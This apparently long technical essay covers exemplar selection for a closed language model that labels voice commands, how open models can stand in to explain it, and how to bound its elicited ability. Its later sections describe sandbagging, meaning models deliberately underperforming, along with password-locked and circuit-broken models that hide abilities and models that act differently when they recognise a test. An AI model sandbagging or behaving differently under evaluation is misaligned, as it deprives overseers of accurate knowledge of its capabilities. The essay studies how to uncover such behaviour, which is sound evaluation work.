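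For rare labels, the case for retrieval rests mostly on arithmetic. If a label occurs on 16 of the firm's 16,000 commands, 40 random exemplars include it about 4% of the time and 200 include it about 18% of the time. A retriever can find it whenever the query resembles one of the 16. This fits the results on TREC with 50 labels and Chung and colleagues' results on BANKING77, a set of bank customers' questions with 77 labels, where similar exemplars consistently beat dissimilar ones. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit advertising, BM25 and an encoder both beat random choice with a Mistral model at almost every number of exemplars. These results don't include separate accuracy figures for rare labels, which the firm could easily calculate with its own data.

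The evidence suggests that careful selection of exemplars helps little with low-resource languages, at least in long prompts. Baek and colleagues included translation from English into Bemba, Northern Kurdish, Ewe and three widely spoken languages. Choosing exemplars by similarity significantly beat choosing them at random in only one of 18 translation comparisons. The shortage of examples was the bigger problem. Having the model write more examples, then filtering out the poor ones, improved results on tasks with little data. A firm adding a language with only a few hundred labelled commands would probably gain more from labelling another few hundred than from a better selector.

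## What the small model's internals reveal about the closed model

Anyone can inspect the selector's internals, but they don't necessarily explain the closed model's answers, even when the selector's exemplars help that model. The firm might find that its selector copies the contact lookup from "Phone Omar's brother" into the label for "call Zoey's wife". That finding alone would not show that the closed model does the same.

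Two models can gain from the same exemplar for different reasons. The small model may copy the lookup because it can't construct one. A much larger model might work out the nesting without help and need the exemplar only for the firm's conventions on brackets and capital letters. Both would score higher with the exemplar, but the small model's internals would show only the copying, so we couldn't infer from them how the larger model uses the exemplar.

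The results in *DETAIL* (2024) illustrate how little a successful transfer reveals about the closed model. The method takes an open model's internal representation of each exemplar, fits a regression from these representations to the labels, and calculates how much each exemplar affects the prediction for a query. The researchers used the open-weight chat model Vicuna-7B to score sets of 20 exemplars this way, removed the ten with the lowest scores and gave the rest to GPT-3.5. Accuracy averaged 71.5% on four classification tasks, compared with 53.6% after removing ten at random. But five of the 20 exemplars had wrong labels, which can mislead any model. When the researchers only reordered the exemplars, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points if three labels were wrong, but changed by between −0.7 and +0.8 points if all were right. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from dealing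 with bad labels, and the results don't show that GPT-3.5 does anything like the regression fitted to Vicuna's representations.

Models also differ in which exemplars help them most. Nguyen and Wong compared influence scores from seven open models and found that at most four of the 400 exemplars per task were among the most helpful or most harmful for all seven. Models from the same family overlapped more. Agreement among seven models is a strict standard, and the scores are noisy estimates, so this result probably overstates the differences. In a simpler test, *Revisiting Demonstration Selection Strategies in In-Context Learning* (2024) drew exemplars at random three times for each query, and the best of the three draws depended on which model answered. A selector can still be useful, since good exemplars are enough for a prompt even if they aren't the very best.

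### Prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity

Chlenski and colleagues measured how well one model can stand in for another, which they call *surrogate fidelity*. They used the same eleven models as in their system-prompt experiment: four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main test was BoolQ, with 3,270 questions that a model answers "true" or "false" after reading a passage. For each prompt x, they recorded ℓ(x), the log-odds of "true" against "false", which are positive when the model favours "true" and further from zero when it is more confident. They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change, called the sentence's *attribution*:

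aᵢ(x) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i)

*Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation, r², between two models' log-odds across all questions. *Attribution fidelity* is the r² between their attributions across all sentences. An r² of 1 means a linear formula converts one model's values exactly into the other's, and an r² of 0 means a linear formula predicts the other model's values no better than their average does.

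Suppose an open model's log-odds on four questions are 2, 1, −1 and −2, and a closed model's are 6, 4, −4 and −6. Prediction fidelity is 0.98, even though the closed model is much more confident, because r² ignores differences of scale. Now suppose the passage for the first question has four sentences:

| Sentence removed | Open model's log-odds | Attribution | Closed model's log-odds | Attribution |
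|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | | 6 | |
| First | −1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Both models answer "true", but the open model's answer depends mostly on the passage's first sentence and the closed model's on the second. Attribution fidelity for this passage is only 0.08. Explaining the closed model's answer by pointing to the first sentence would therefore be wrong.

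### Results on BoolQ

Across the 55 possible pairs of eleven models, median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and median attribution fidelity was 0.451, with prediction fidelity higher in every pair. When Chlenski and colleagues removed single words instead of sentences, on a sample of 10,000 words, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. It is therefore much safer to claim that both models rely on the same sentence than that they rely on the same word.

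Random variation between runs explains very little of this disagreement. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times and calculated that even the noisiest pair, GPT-4o with GPT-4.1, could have reached 0.913. Some of the agreement comes from the question rather than the passage. Removing the question moves almost any model away from its answer, so two models that give the same answer will seem to agree about the question's importance. When the researchers counted only sentences in the passage, median fidelity was 0.404. It dropped to 0.017 when they shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same position and the same answers, so the 0.404 reflects agreement about what the sentences say.

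The gap between the two measures is hard to interpret because BoolQ's log-odds form two clusters, one for "true" and one for "false". Two models that usually give the same answer will have a high r² for that reason alone, even if their confidence within each cluster is unrelated. Attributions are differences between log-odds, so the clustering doesn't inflate their r². The next table separates the questions by their correct answer.

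| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Within one answer, the gap is small or absent, and when both models are also right, it reverses. The reversal comes partly from the selection, since keeping only the correct answers to one kind of question leaves a narrow range of log-odds to compare. Still, attribution fidelity is moderate in every row of the table, and prediction fidelity depends heavily on which questions are included, which undermines the simple summary that models agree on answers and disagree on reasons.

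Prediction fidelity is still a useful way to choose an open model for this kind of study. Pairs with higher prediction fidelity nearly always had higher attribution fidelity, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the 55 pairs. Measuring prediction fidelity takes one call per question, while attributions need another call for every sentence. Model family is a weaker guide. On BoolQ, median attribution fidelity was 0.489 within families and 0.439 between them, but on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun-like blank refers to, it was lower within families.

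### Attention and other internal signals

The previous sections treat the open model as a black box too. We can explain the closed model by looking inside the open one only if some internal signal predicts what influences the closed model's answers. The obvious candidate is attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it processes the text.

Chlenski and colleagues averaged the attention each sentence received and found that the results were very similar across open models, with a median r² of 0.904. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose predictions and attributions matched the other models' poorly, had attention patterns like those of the larger Qwen models. But an open model's attention predicted another model's attributions with a median r² of 0.002. Two models can therefore have nearly identical attention maps while their answers depend on different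 sentences.

That comparison puts attention at a slight disadvantage, because an attribution can be negative and attention cannot. A sentence may receive a lot of attention because it counts against the answer. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at the size of the attributions, average attention explained about 20% of the variation. Part of that came from the question, which gets a lot of attention and matters a lot in every model. On passage sentences alone, average attention explained 12% to 14%.

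Another internal signal did better. Let z be the list of numbers in a model's last layer from which it computes the next token, and let v be the direction in that layer that separates "true" from "false". If removing a sentence changes z by Δz, the sentence's attribution is

a = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v)

Here ‖Δz‖ is the size of the change in z, ‖v‖ is constant for each model, and the cosine measures how far the change points towards "true" or away from it. A removal can change z a lot without changing the answer if Δz is at right angles to v.

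For passage sentences, the r² between open models was 0.599 for the size of the change and 0.137 for its direction. The size of the change in an open model also explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. An open model's internals can therefore indicate fairly well how much a sentence matters to another model, but they are a poor guide to which answer it favours. Direction matters more when choosing exemplars, because it distinguishes helpful exemplars from harmful ones.

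### Where an open model explains a closed one well

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reports much closer agreement between small and large models than the BoolQ results do. They removed sentences from the passages in HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and recorded how the log-probability of a 70-billion-weight Llama's answer changed under each model. The changes in the 70-billion-weight model correlated at 0.94 with those in an 8-billion-weight Llama and at 0.88 with those in a 1-billion-weight Llama. Squaring these correlations to match the figures above gives 0.88 and 0.77.

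Belonging to the same family can't be the whole explanation, because Chlenski and colleagues also paired an 8-billion-weight Llama with three larger ones, and median attribution fidelity on BoolQ was 0.450. One difference is that Liu, Kandpal and Raffel had every model score the large model's answer, so the answer the small model would have given mattered less. Another is that answers to questions of this kind usually depend on a few sentences. If those sentences have large effects in both models and the rest have almost none, the correlation will be high.

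A case study of GPT-4o by Chlenski and colleagues supports the second explanation. They used Qwen 2.5-14B as the open model and sorted the BoolQ prompts by *support*, which is how strongly Qwen's answer depends on a single sentence in the passage. To calculate it, they made each sentence's attribution positive if the sentence favoured Qwen's answer and negative if it didn't, then took the highest value. In the example with four sentences, the open model's support is 3.

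| Prompts | Qwen and GPT-4o have the same most influential sentence | r² for passage sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Top third by Qwen's support | 82% | 0.57 |
| The rest | 47% | 0.14 |

On the top third, picking a sentence at random would match GPT-4o's choice 29% of the time, and picking the one that shares the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time. Qwen's 82% is therefore 19 points better than word matching, which is useful but much less impressive than the 82% alone suggests. The pattern held for the five other models accessed through APIs, whose choices matched Qwen's 76% to 86% of the time on the top third and 43% to 53% on the rest. It also held when an 8-billion-parameter Llama replaced Qwen.

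A user can calculate support from the open model alone and so know in advance which explanations to trust more. The open model's confidence doesn't work as a substitute. A model can have high confidence in an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence, and when Chlenski and colleagues sorted prompts by confidence, matches were no more frequent in the top third for any of the twelve pairs they tried.

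The method works mainly for answers of "true". Qwen answered "true" to more than 80% of the prompts in the top third, probably because a passage usually states a true answer in one place. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, and removing sentences can't reveal that.

Using Qwen to explain a closed model's answers also fails for most of the wrong ones, which a user would most want explained. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer as a closed model, the two models shared 66% to 80% of the top third of sentences ranked by influence. When the closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, they shared 40% to 49%, no more than on prompts with low support.

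### Removing one exemplar at a time

The same test could work with exemplars in place of sentences. This is a proposal, since the BoolQ prompts contained no exemplars. For exemplar j in a prompt, the attribution would be

aⱼ = ℓ(all exemplars) − ℓ(all exemplars except j)

where ℓ is now the log-odds of the correct answer against the wrong one. With a target that returns log-probabilities, the firm could proceed as follows:

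1. Take 100 test commands and build a prompt with ten exemplars for each.
2. End each prompt with a yes/no question about the command's label, such as whether it contains a contact lookup.
3. Record the log-odds in the selector and in the target, first with all ten exemplars and then with each one removed.
4. Calculate the r² between the two models' 1,000 attributions.
5. Run the target a second time and correlate its attributions with those from the first run.

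The two runs take 2,200 calls to the target. The second run shows the highest r² a selector could reach. If the target's attributions correlate at only 0.8 between runs, no selector can reach an r² above 0.8, and a measured r² of 0.4 is half of what was attainable. The yes/no question makes the log-odds easy to read, but an exemplar that helps a model answer a question about a label may not help it write the label.

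Position could make the two models seem more alike than they are, since the last exemplar in a prompt often has the most effect. To test for this, the firm can shuffle the selector's attributions among exemplars in the same position and recalculate r². Any r² that remains comes from position rather than the exemplars' content. The firm should also check how well simple text similarity to the command, such as a BM25 score, predicts the target's attributions. If it predicts them as well as the selector's attributions do, the selector adds nothing to the explanation.

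Duplicates are a more serious problem. If a prompt has two exemplars with a contact lookup, removing either one may change nothing because the other is still there, and the test will then wrongly rate both as useless. *DETAIL* gave wrong labels to four exemplars in each set of 20 and tried to find them. Ranking exemplars by the effect of removing them did little better than checking them in random order, possibly because of duplicates. The firm could reduce the problem by removing all exemplars that share a label structure at once.

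If the target returns only text, the firm has to count correct answers over repeated runs. Running each prompt 20 times would take 22,000 calls for 100 commands and detect only large effects. Removing exemplars in three or four groups instead of one by one would cut the calls by more than half and make the effects larger.

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published experiment, which used small Qwen 2.5 models to rank the exemplars in GPT-4o's prompts with Kernel SHAP. This method runs the model on many random subsets of the exemplars and fits a linear formula that estimates how much each one contributes. Because it removes several exemplars at once, duplicates are less of a problem.

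The researchers then deleted the lowest-ranked exemplars while GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could delete 60.5% of the exemplars using GPT-4o's own rankings, 55.4% using Qwen's rankings and 45.9% in random order. Liu, Yu and colleagues report that Qwen's rankings achieved 91.7% of the deletion possible with GPT-4o's. Qwen's rankings provided 65% of the improvement over random order that GPT-4o's rankings did.

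Qwen did better at finding exemplars that the researchers had poisoned. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, GPT-4o's accuracy was 79.6% after random deletions, 90.7% after deletions based on Qwen's scores and 91.5% after deletions based on its own scores. This is an easier test than ranking exemplars that are all correct, because an exemplar built to do damage may harm most models, as with the wrong labels in *DETAIL*. Both experiments measure whether Qwen's rankings are useful for GPT-4o. Two models can produce equally useful rankings while giving individual exemplars quite different scores, so the firm would still need the r² to claim that an exemplar matters for both models.

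The firm could also use the attributions from this test to check the selector's internals without any more calls. It could measure how well an internal signal, such as attention or the scores from *DETAIL*, predicts the target's attributions. Only a signal that predicts them well would be worth including in an explanation of the target, and it would explain which exemplars matter but not how the target uses them.

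### Asking the closed model follow-up questions

The firm can also learn about the closed model by questioning it directly. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, let a model answer and then put about 50 yes/no questions to it, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" They recorded the probability of "yes" for each question and used these probabilities, together with some simpler measures of confidence, to predict whether the original answer was right. The predictor is a weighted sum:

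score = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β_d z_d

Each z is either the probability of a "yes" answer to one question or one of the simpler measures. Training on answers already marked right or wrong sets the weights β.

The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that the predictor scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gets 0.5. For GPT-4o-mini, the predictor reached 0.73 on school maths problems and 0.79 on programming problems, while no other method tested got above 0.56 on either. Asking the model how confident it was after it had answered gave about 0.55 and 0.52, so nearly all the useful information came from combining many questions. The lead was smaller for GPT-3.5 on the maths problems, at 0.77 against 0.75 for a method that samples several answers and compares their meanings.

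The approach also works without log-probabilities. When Sam and colleagues estimated the probabilities for GPT-3.5 by sampling its answers repeatedly, AUROC fell by less than 0.02 on a test of detecting made-up statements. But sampling takes several calls per question instead of one. Even with one call each, fifty questions about one command, with 2,000 tokens of exemplars per question, come to 100,000 tokens of input. That costs 80 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's standard rate, or about two cents if nearly all of it comes from stored text. This is affordable for a test but probably not for every command from every customer.

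The same probabilities can also be used to detect changes behind the API. Such a predictor could often distinguish Llama models of different sizes almost perfectly on BoolQ. Another detected, with 93% accuracy, whether GPT-4o-mini had a system prompt telling it to answer incorrectly. The firm could add a few dozen such questions to its weekly check for unannounced updates.

The closed model's replies are not explanations, and Sam and colleagues use them to predict whether its answers are correct. For example, they ask the model whether its responses are free from bias. A "yes" is useful if it tends to go with correct answers, even if it is false. The predictor can't show which exemplar caused an error. But unlike an open stand-in, it uses the closed model's own behaviour, so it can flag errors that the selector doesn't make.

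The firm could therefore use follow-up questions to decide which commands to examine. It would train the predictor on 1,000 commands whose labels it knows, use it to find the commands that the target most likely gets wrong, and then remove exemplars one at a time from the target's prompts for those commands. With ten exemplars, that takes eleven calls per command for each run. Because this tests the closed model directly, the firm doesn't have to assume that the selector works the same way.

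## What an elicited score says about the closed model's ability

Suppose the closed model labels 55% of 500 test commands correctly with the selector's exemplars. This shows that the model can do about that well with this help. It doesn't show that 55% is the best it can do, or that it could label the commands without first seeing such similar examples.

### The lower-bound argument

The claim that the target can do at least this well rests on three premises:

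1. The target labelled 275 of the 500 commands correctly.
2. The 500 commands are a random sample of what customers say, and nobody used them to choose the exemplars.
3. The firm can build prompts in the same way for any new command.

The first two premises make it likely that the target's true accuracy with these prompts is close to 55%. The standard error is 2.2 points, so the firm can be 95% confident that the true figure is above 51%. The third premise turns this into a statement about ability. If A(p) is the target's true accuracy with prompts built by method p, its ability is the highest accuracy that any method can reach:

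ability = max A(p) ≥ A(selector)

The closed model's highest score across all choices of exemplars is at least as high as its score with any one choice. The score the firm elicits is therefore a valid lower bound on that maximum, however the firm found its exemplars and even if its selector works for the wrong reasons.

Treating the score as an upper bound on the model's ability requires a fourth premise, that no other prompt does better, and testing five arms gives little support for that premise. On Shi and colleagues' shape-naming task, for example, GPT-4.1 did little more than half as well with DeepSeek-V3's instruction as with one tuned on GPT-4.1 itself.

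The firm usually needs only a lower bound, because it wants to know whether the assistant will work. People who test models for dangerous abilities often need an upper bound. They want to know that a model can't help someone build a weapon, and they can't conclude that from a low score with one set of exemplars.

### Ability revealed and ability supplied

Exemplars *reveal* an ability if the model could already do the task and only needed to see what the user wanted. They *supply* the ability if they contain part of the answer, such as a label structure the model can copy, as GPT-Neo mostly did on MTOP.

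For a product, it doesn't matter whether the target's score depends on copying from the exemplars, unless the firm wants to predict how the target will handle commands without exemplars it can copy, such as those for a new feature with a new label structure. A score that depends on copying will overestimate how well the target handles those commands.

The distinction isn't sharp, because any model has to learn the firm's notation from the prompt, and learning from a few exemplars is itself an ability. But the firm can measure how much the score depends on exemplars that nearly contain the answer. Three controls help with this, all using the same 500 commands and the same written description of the notation.

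| Control | What the firm changes | What a large drop suggests | Another possible reason for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | gives each exemplar the label of another one in the prompt | the target relies on how commands go with labels | the wrong labels misled it |
| Another task | uses exemplars from a different task, such as sorting news stories | the target needs to see this task | the description of the notation is poor |
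| No near-duplicates | removes exemplars that differ from the test command only in names or a word or two | the exemplars supplied much of the answer | the remaining exemplars are less relevant in other ways |

Suppose the score is 55% with the selector's exemplars, 47% without near-duplicates, 21% with shuffled labels and 12% with exemplars from another task. Near-duplicates then account for about 8 points, and the target still does fairly well without them. The 34-point drop from shuffling is harder to interpret, because wrong labels also mislead the target. The firm could add a test condition that lists the same labels without any commands, to show the target the notation without misleading it.

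A fourth check can be run without the target. A short program copies the label of the nearest exemplar and swaps in the names from the new command, much as Liu and colleagues copied the nearest answer on Natural Questions. If the program gets 40% right, much of the target's 55% can be achieved without understanding the commands.

Fine-tuning raises the same problem, since training examples can teach a model as well as reveal what it knows. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports tests on three benchmarks but takes its 400 supervision and tuning questions from only one, the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU. Another, WMDP, covers knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. General exam questions can teach a model little about weapons, so an improvement on WMDP would mostly reflect what the model already knew.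 The firm could similarly give the target exemplars about alarms and recipes and test it on calls.

### When the exemplars don't help

If the selector's exemplars leave the score where it was, the target may lack the ability. There are also other explanations:

- The selector chose exemplars that don't suit the target, as GPT-Neo seems to have done for LLaMA-7B on PAWS.
- The format is at fault. The target may find the right label but write it in a form that the scoring program rejects.
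- A safeguard is declining some of the requests.
- The vendor is serving a weakened version of the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists this among common problems and recommends checking results against the developer's published scores.
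- The model is withholding the ability. Evaluators call this *sandbagging* when a model strategically does worse than it could.

A small calculation shows how much these possibilities weaken the evidence. Suppose the firm starts out thinking there is an even chance that the target can handle nested labels. If it can't, the test will show no gain 95% of the time. If it can, the selector's exemplars might still fail to bring the ability out 40% of the time. After a test with no gain, the chance that the target has the ability is

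0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.30

The failure lowers the chance that the target has the ability from 50% to 30%. If the firm had used the target's own answers to search for exemplars, and that search missed a real ability only 10% of the time, the same result would have lowered the chance to about 10%. These probabilities are guesses, but a failed test is weak evidence about the target unless the method would probably have worked on a model with the ability.

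Some of the explanations for a low score are easy to check. Reading fifty wrong answers will usually reveal a format problem or a refusal, and a small native search will show whether the selector is the cause. Sandbagging is much harder to rule out, because a model that withholds an ability may give answers that look like genuine mistakes.

### The Elicitation Game

To test which techniques uncover a withheld ability, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained language models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Their password-locked models simply learned to answer well with the password and badly without it. They also introduced a second kind, designed to be harder to unlock, which uses circuit-breaking to protect the hidden ability. Developers originally used this training method to make models safer by disrupting the internal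 states that lead to harmful answers.

The researchers hold the password, so they can find out how well each model really does and compare that with what a technique achieves:

share recovered = (score with the technique − score when locked) / (score with the password − score when locked)

With made-up scores of 25% when locked, 65% with the password and 57% with exemplars, the exemplars recover 32 of the 40 points lost to locking, or 80%. Nobody can do this calculation for an ordinary closed model, because no password unlocks its full ability.

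The tests used multiple-choice questions from WMDP and a set of programming tasks called APPS. The table gives the results for the circuit-broken models.

| Technique | Access it needs | Multiple choice | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, including exemplars and prefilled answers | an ordinary API, if it accepts prefilling | recovered the ability | failed |
| Activation steering, which alters the model's internal states as it runs | internal states | failed | failed |
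| Fine-tuning | the weights, or an API that offers fine-tuning | recovered the ability | recovered the ability |

Password-locked models were easier to unlock, and combining techniques generally worked better than using one alone. Fine-tuning the circuit-broken models to stop refusing requests also recovered their coding ability. That training contains no solutions to programming problems, so the models must already have had the ability.

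Prompting may have failed on code because a program runs to hundreds of tokens, and the prompt has to overcome the lock for all of them. A multiple-choice answer takes only one token. If this explanation is right, the firm's labels, which run to dozens of tokens, should be harder to elicit by prompting than multiple-choice answers but easier than code.

Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever it is possible. A customer whose vendor doesn't offer it has to rely on prompting, which may also be restricted. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, doesn't accept prefilled answers, so a tester can't combine them with exemplars as the researchers did. Newer techniques may not help either. The method in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* requires access to the weights because it finds and alters particular attention heads,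 the parts of a model that pass information between tokens.

A high score is just as good a lower bound on the model's ability when the API offers only prompting. A low score on multiple-choice questions, after a serious attempt with several combined techniques, is some evidence of inability. But a low score on code or other long answers is very weak evidence if there is any reason to suspect sandbagging.

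A selector may be especially poor at uncovering a withheld ability because it picks exemplars that help a small model find the answer. A model that already has the answer but withholds it might need something quite different. *The Elicitation Game* didn't test exemplars chosen by another model.

These models also underperform because researchers trained them to. Abilities might be easier or harder to elicit from a model that underperforms for another reason, so the results show that prompting can miss an ability completely but not how often this happens.

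### When prompting is good evidence

Sandbagging isn't always a serious possibility, and a tester without fine-tuning can sometimes argue that prompting comes close to a model's full ability. The argument goes like this:

1. There are only a few plausible reasons for a model to do worse than it could. It might be sandbagging, avoiding harmful tasks, or imitating how a person would do the task when it knows a better way.
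2. If the cause affects many tasks, it would also have lowered the model's performance in training. Training the model to be helpful would therefore have removed most of it.
3. What remains is sandbagging aimed at the few tests that matter, and there is evidence that this model doesn't do that.

The conclusion is that a good search over prompts gives a score near the model's real limit.

The second premise holds best for a *helpful-only* model, a version the developer has trained to comply with every request. Customers normally get a version with safeguards, which may refuse tasks that look dangerous or do badly on them. This difference hardly matters for voice commands.

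Several kinds of evidence could support the third premise. The model may be unable to conceive of sandbagging as a strategy, although this has become hard to maintain now that leading models can readily explain sandbagging. Its scores may fit the trend set by earlier models. Its accuracy may fall as questions get harder, as it does for most models. Sandbagging on only a few tasks could leave an odd gap in this pattern, and training could remove the behavior if the model sandbags on many.

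The firm can easily check the pattern by sorting its test commands by number of nested intents. If the target gets 80% right on commands with no nested intents, 55% with one and 20% with two, nothing looks suspicious. If it gets 30%, 60% and 25%, something is wrong with the simplest commands, and a format problem is the first thing to look for.

The argument is persuasive for the firm's task, since it is hard to see why a model would hide its ability to label a request for an alarm. But the argument also assumes a thorough search over prompts, and choosing exemplars on a different model doesn't provide one. The third premise is much more doubtful for dangerous abilities. The International Network warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test, and that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

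Testers can also make the narrower claim that no likely attacker would find a better prompt, because the testers have more skill, time and money than the attackers they have in mind. This is easier to defend than the claim that no prompt could do better, but it can stop being true when someone publishes a better technique.

### What a finite test can settle

Another objection applies even to honest models. A test contains only some of the tasks that an ability covers. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) works out when a finite test is enough. The answer depends on whether the claim is about average performance or about every case.

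Random sampling is enough to estimate a model's average accuracy, even if the model is a black box. The firm's 500 commands give that average to within about 4 percentage points.

Averages for several groups of customers can cost more. Suppose the firm wants the accuracy for each of m = 10 countries, with an error of at most ε in all of them and a chance of at most δ of missing that goal. A test of the following size is sufficient, up to a constant factor:

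n ≈ (1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²

V measures how little the groups overlap. To find it, the tester looks for a single pool of test commands that represents every group as well as possible. For a group that uses command z with frequency p(z), where the pool has it with frequency q(z), the mismatch is

χ² = Σ q(z) · (p(z)/q(z) − 1)²

and V is the mismatch for the worst-represented group. If the ten countries have no commands in common and each supplies a tenth of the pool, every group's commands are ten times as frequent in the group as in the pool. The mismatch is then 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9, so 1 + V is 10, and the shared pool saves nothing. If instead no command is more than 1.5 times as frequent in any country as in the pool, 1 + V is at most 1.5. A single test can then cover all ten countries at little extra cost.

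Claims about every case are different. Suppose the firm wants to know how many of all possible commands the target gets wrong. To keep the mathematics simple, let each command consist of 40 yes/no features, which gives 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible commands. The proof compares two models. The first makes no mistakes, while the second fails on a block of 275,000 consecutive commands, placed at random. If the firm tests a million commands, the chance that any of them falls in the block is at most

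1,000,000 × 275,000 / 1.1 trillion = 0.25

So at least three times in four, the firm sees a million correct answers from either model and can't tell which one it has. Whatever number of failures it then reports will be wrong by at least about 137,000 for one of the two. Choosing the commands cleverly or adapting to earlier answers doesn't help. The general theorem says that no tester limited to T queries can reliably count the failures to within M if

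T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²

where n is the number of features. It covers every model that a Boolean circuit of modest size can represent, a circuit being a network of simple logic gates. The size can be far smaller than the number of queries, so the problem isn't that the faulty model has to be complicated.

In the example, the 275,000 failures amount to about one in every four million commands. A firm that cares about average accuracy can ignore them, but they matter to a tester who wants to certify that a model *never* does something.

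The same reasoning applies if the block stands for prompts that unlock a hidden ability instead of commands that the model gets wrong. If the only way to unlock the ability is a password of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and a million random guesses have about a one in 209,000 chance of including the right one. No finite set of prompts can therefore guarantee that a closed model lacks an ability.

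However, the proof is about the worst possible model, and trained models may be easier to test. In *The Elicitation Game*, exemplars unlocked the multiple-choice ability without the password. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski also describe a class of models that is easy to test. Each model either follows a certain kind of rule exactly or breaks it on half of all inputs, so twenty random tests will almost certainly expose a faulty one. They expect results like their negative theorem to hold for neural networks too, but they haven't proved this. For now, the theorem justifies rejecting claims of certainty but not dismissing careful testing.

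### What official guidance asks for

Public bodies that evaluate AI mostly want to avoid underestimating a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. It also says that current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, which is a reason to be careful with exemplars chosen on a different model. The institute's researchers start with a suitable baseline and a pilot study, guard against test data leaking into the prompts, and record both failed and successful attempts.

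The International Network describes elicitation as trial and adjustment on the model under test. It points out that a model's poor performance with one prompt is weak evidence of what it could do with a better one. The selector's exemplars would be a reasonable starting point for this process but couldn't replace it.

The guidance also recommends adjusting prompts on one set of questions and reporting results on another, and calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the data for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Applied to the 700 commands the firm set aside for validation and testing, this split would leave about 175 for the final test instead of 500, and the standard error at 55% accuracy would rise from 2.2 to 3.8 points. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the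 firm has good reason to keep its 500 test commands.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that evaluators get the best performance they can by adjusting prompts, adding software around the model, fine-tuning it, or other means. If an attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the evaluators should allow for the difference when they interpret the results. Under the draft, developers can use similar models to forecast what a new one will be able to do, but they should state how uncertain the forecast is and then test the new model itself. A second voluntary draft, on automated benchmarks, was open for comment until the end of March 2026. NIST says in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that such tests can't meet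 every objective of an evaluation.

The European Union's code of practice is more specific about access. Companies can sign it voluntarily as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that reduces the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it. The chapter suggests methods such as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Signatories must at least match what relevant attackers could do and test the model with the kinds of tools and software its users will have.

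For a full risk assessment, signatories also commit to giving evaluators adequate resources:

- access, where appropriate, to the model's internal activations, its gradients (which show how changes to the weights would affect its output) and its raw output scores
- access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if there is one
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results
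- enough time, for which the code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period in most cases
- enough computing power and engineering support, including help with bugs and refusals that would lower the scores

Independent external evaluators should get adequate access and resources on the same basis, and the developer may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. Signatories don't need external evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one that has already passed, or if they search early and still can't find anyone qualified. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

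These commitments cover people who evaluate a model for serious risks to society, so they don't entitle ordinary customers to the same access. If the firm wants to publish a claim about what its target *can't* do, it could ask the vendor for fine-tuning access or for the results of evaluations that used fine-tuning.
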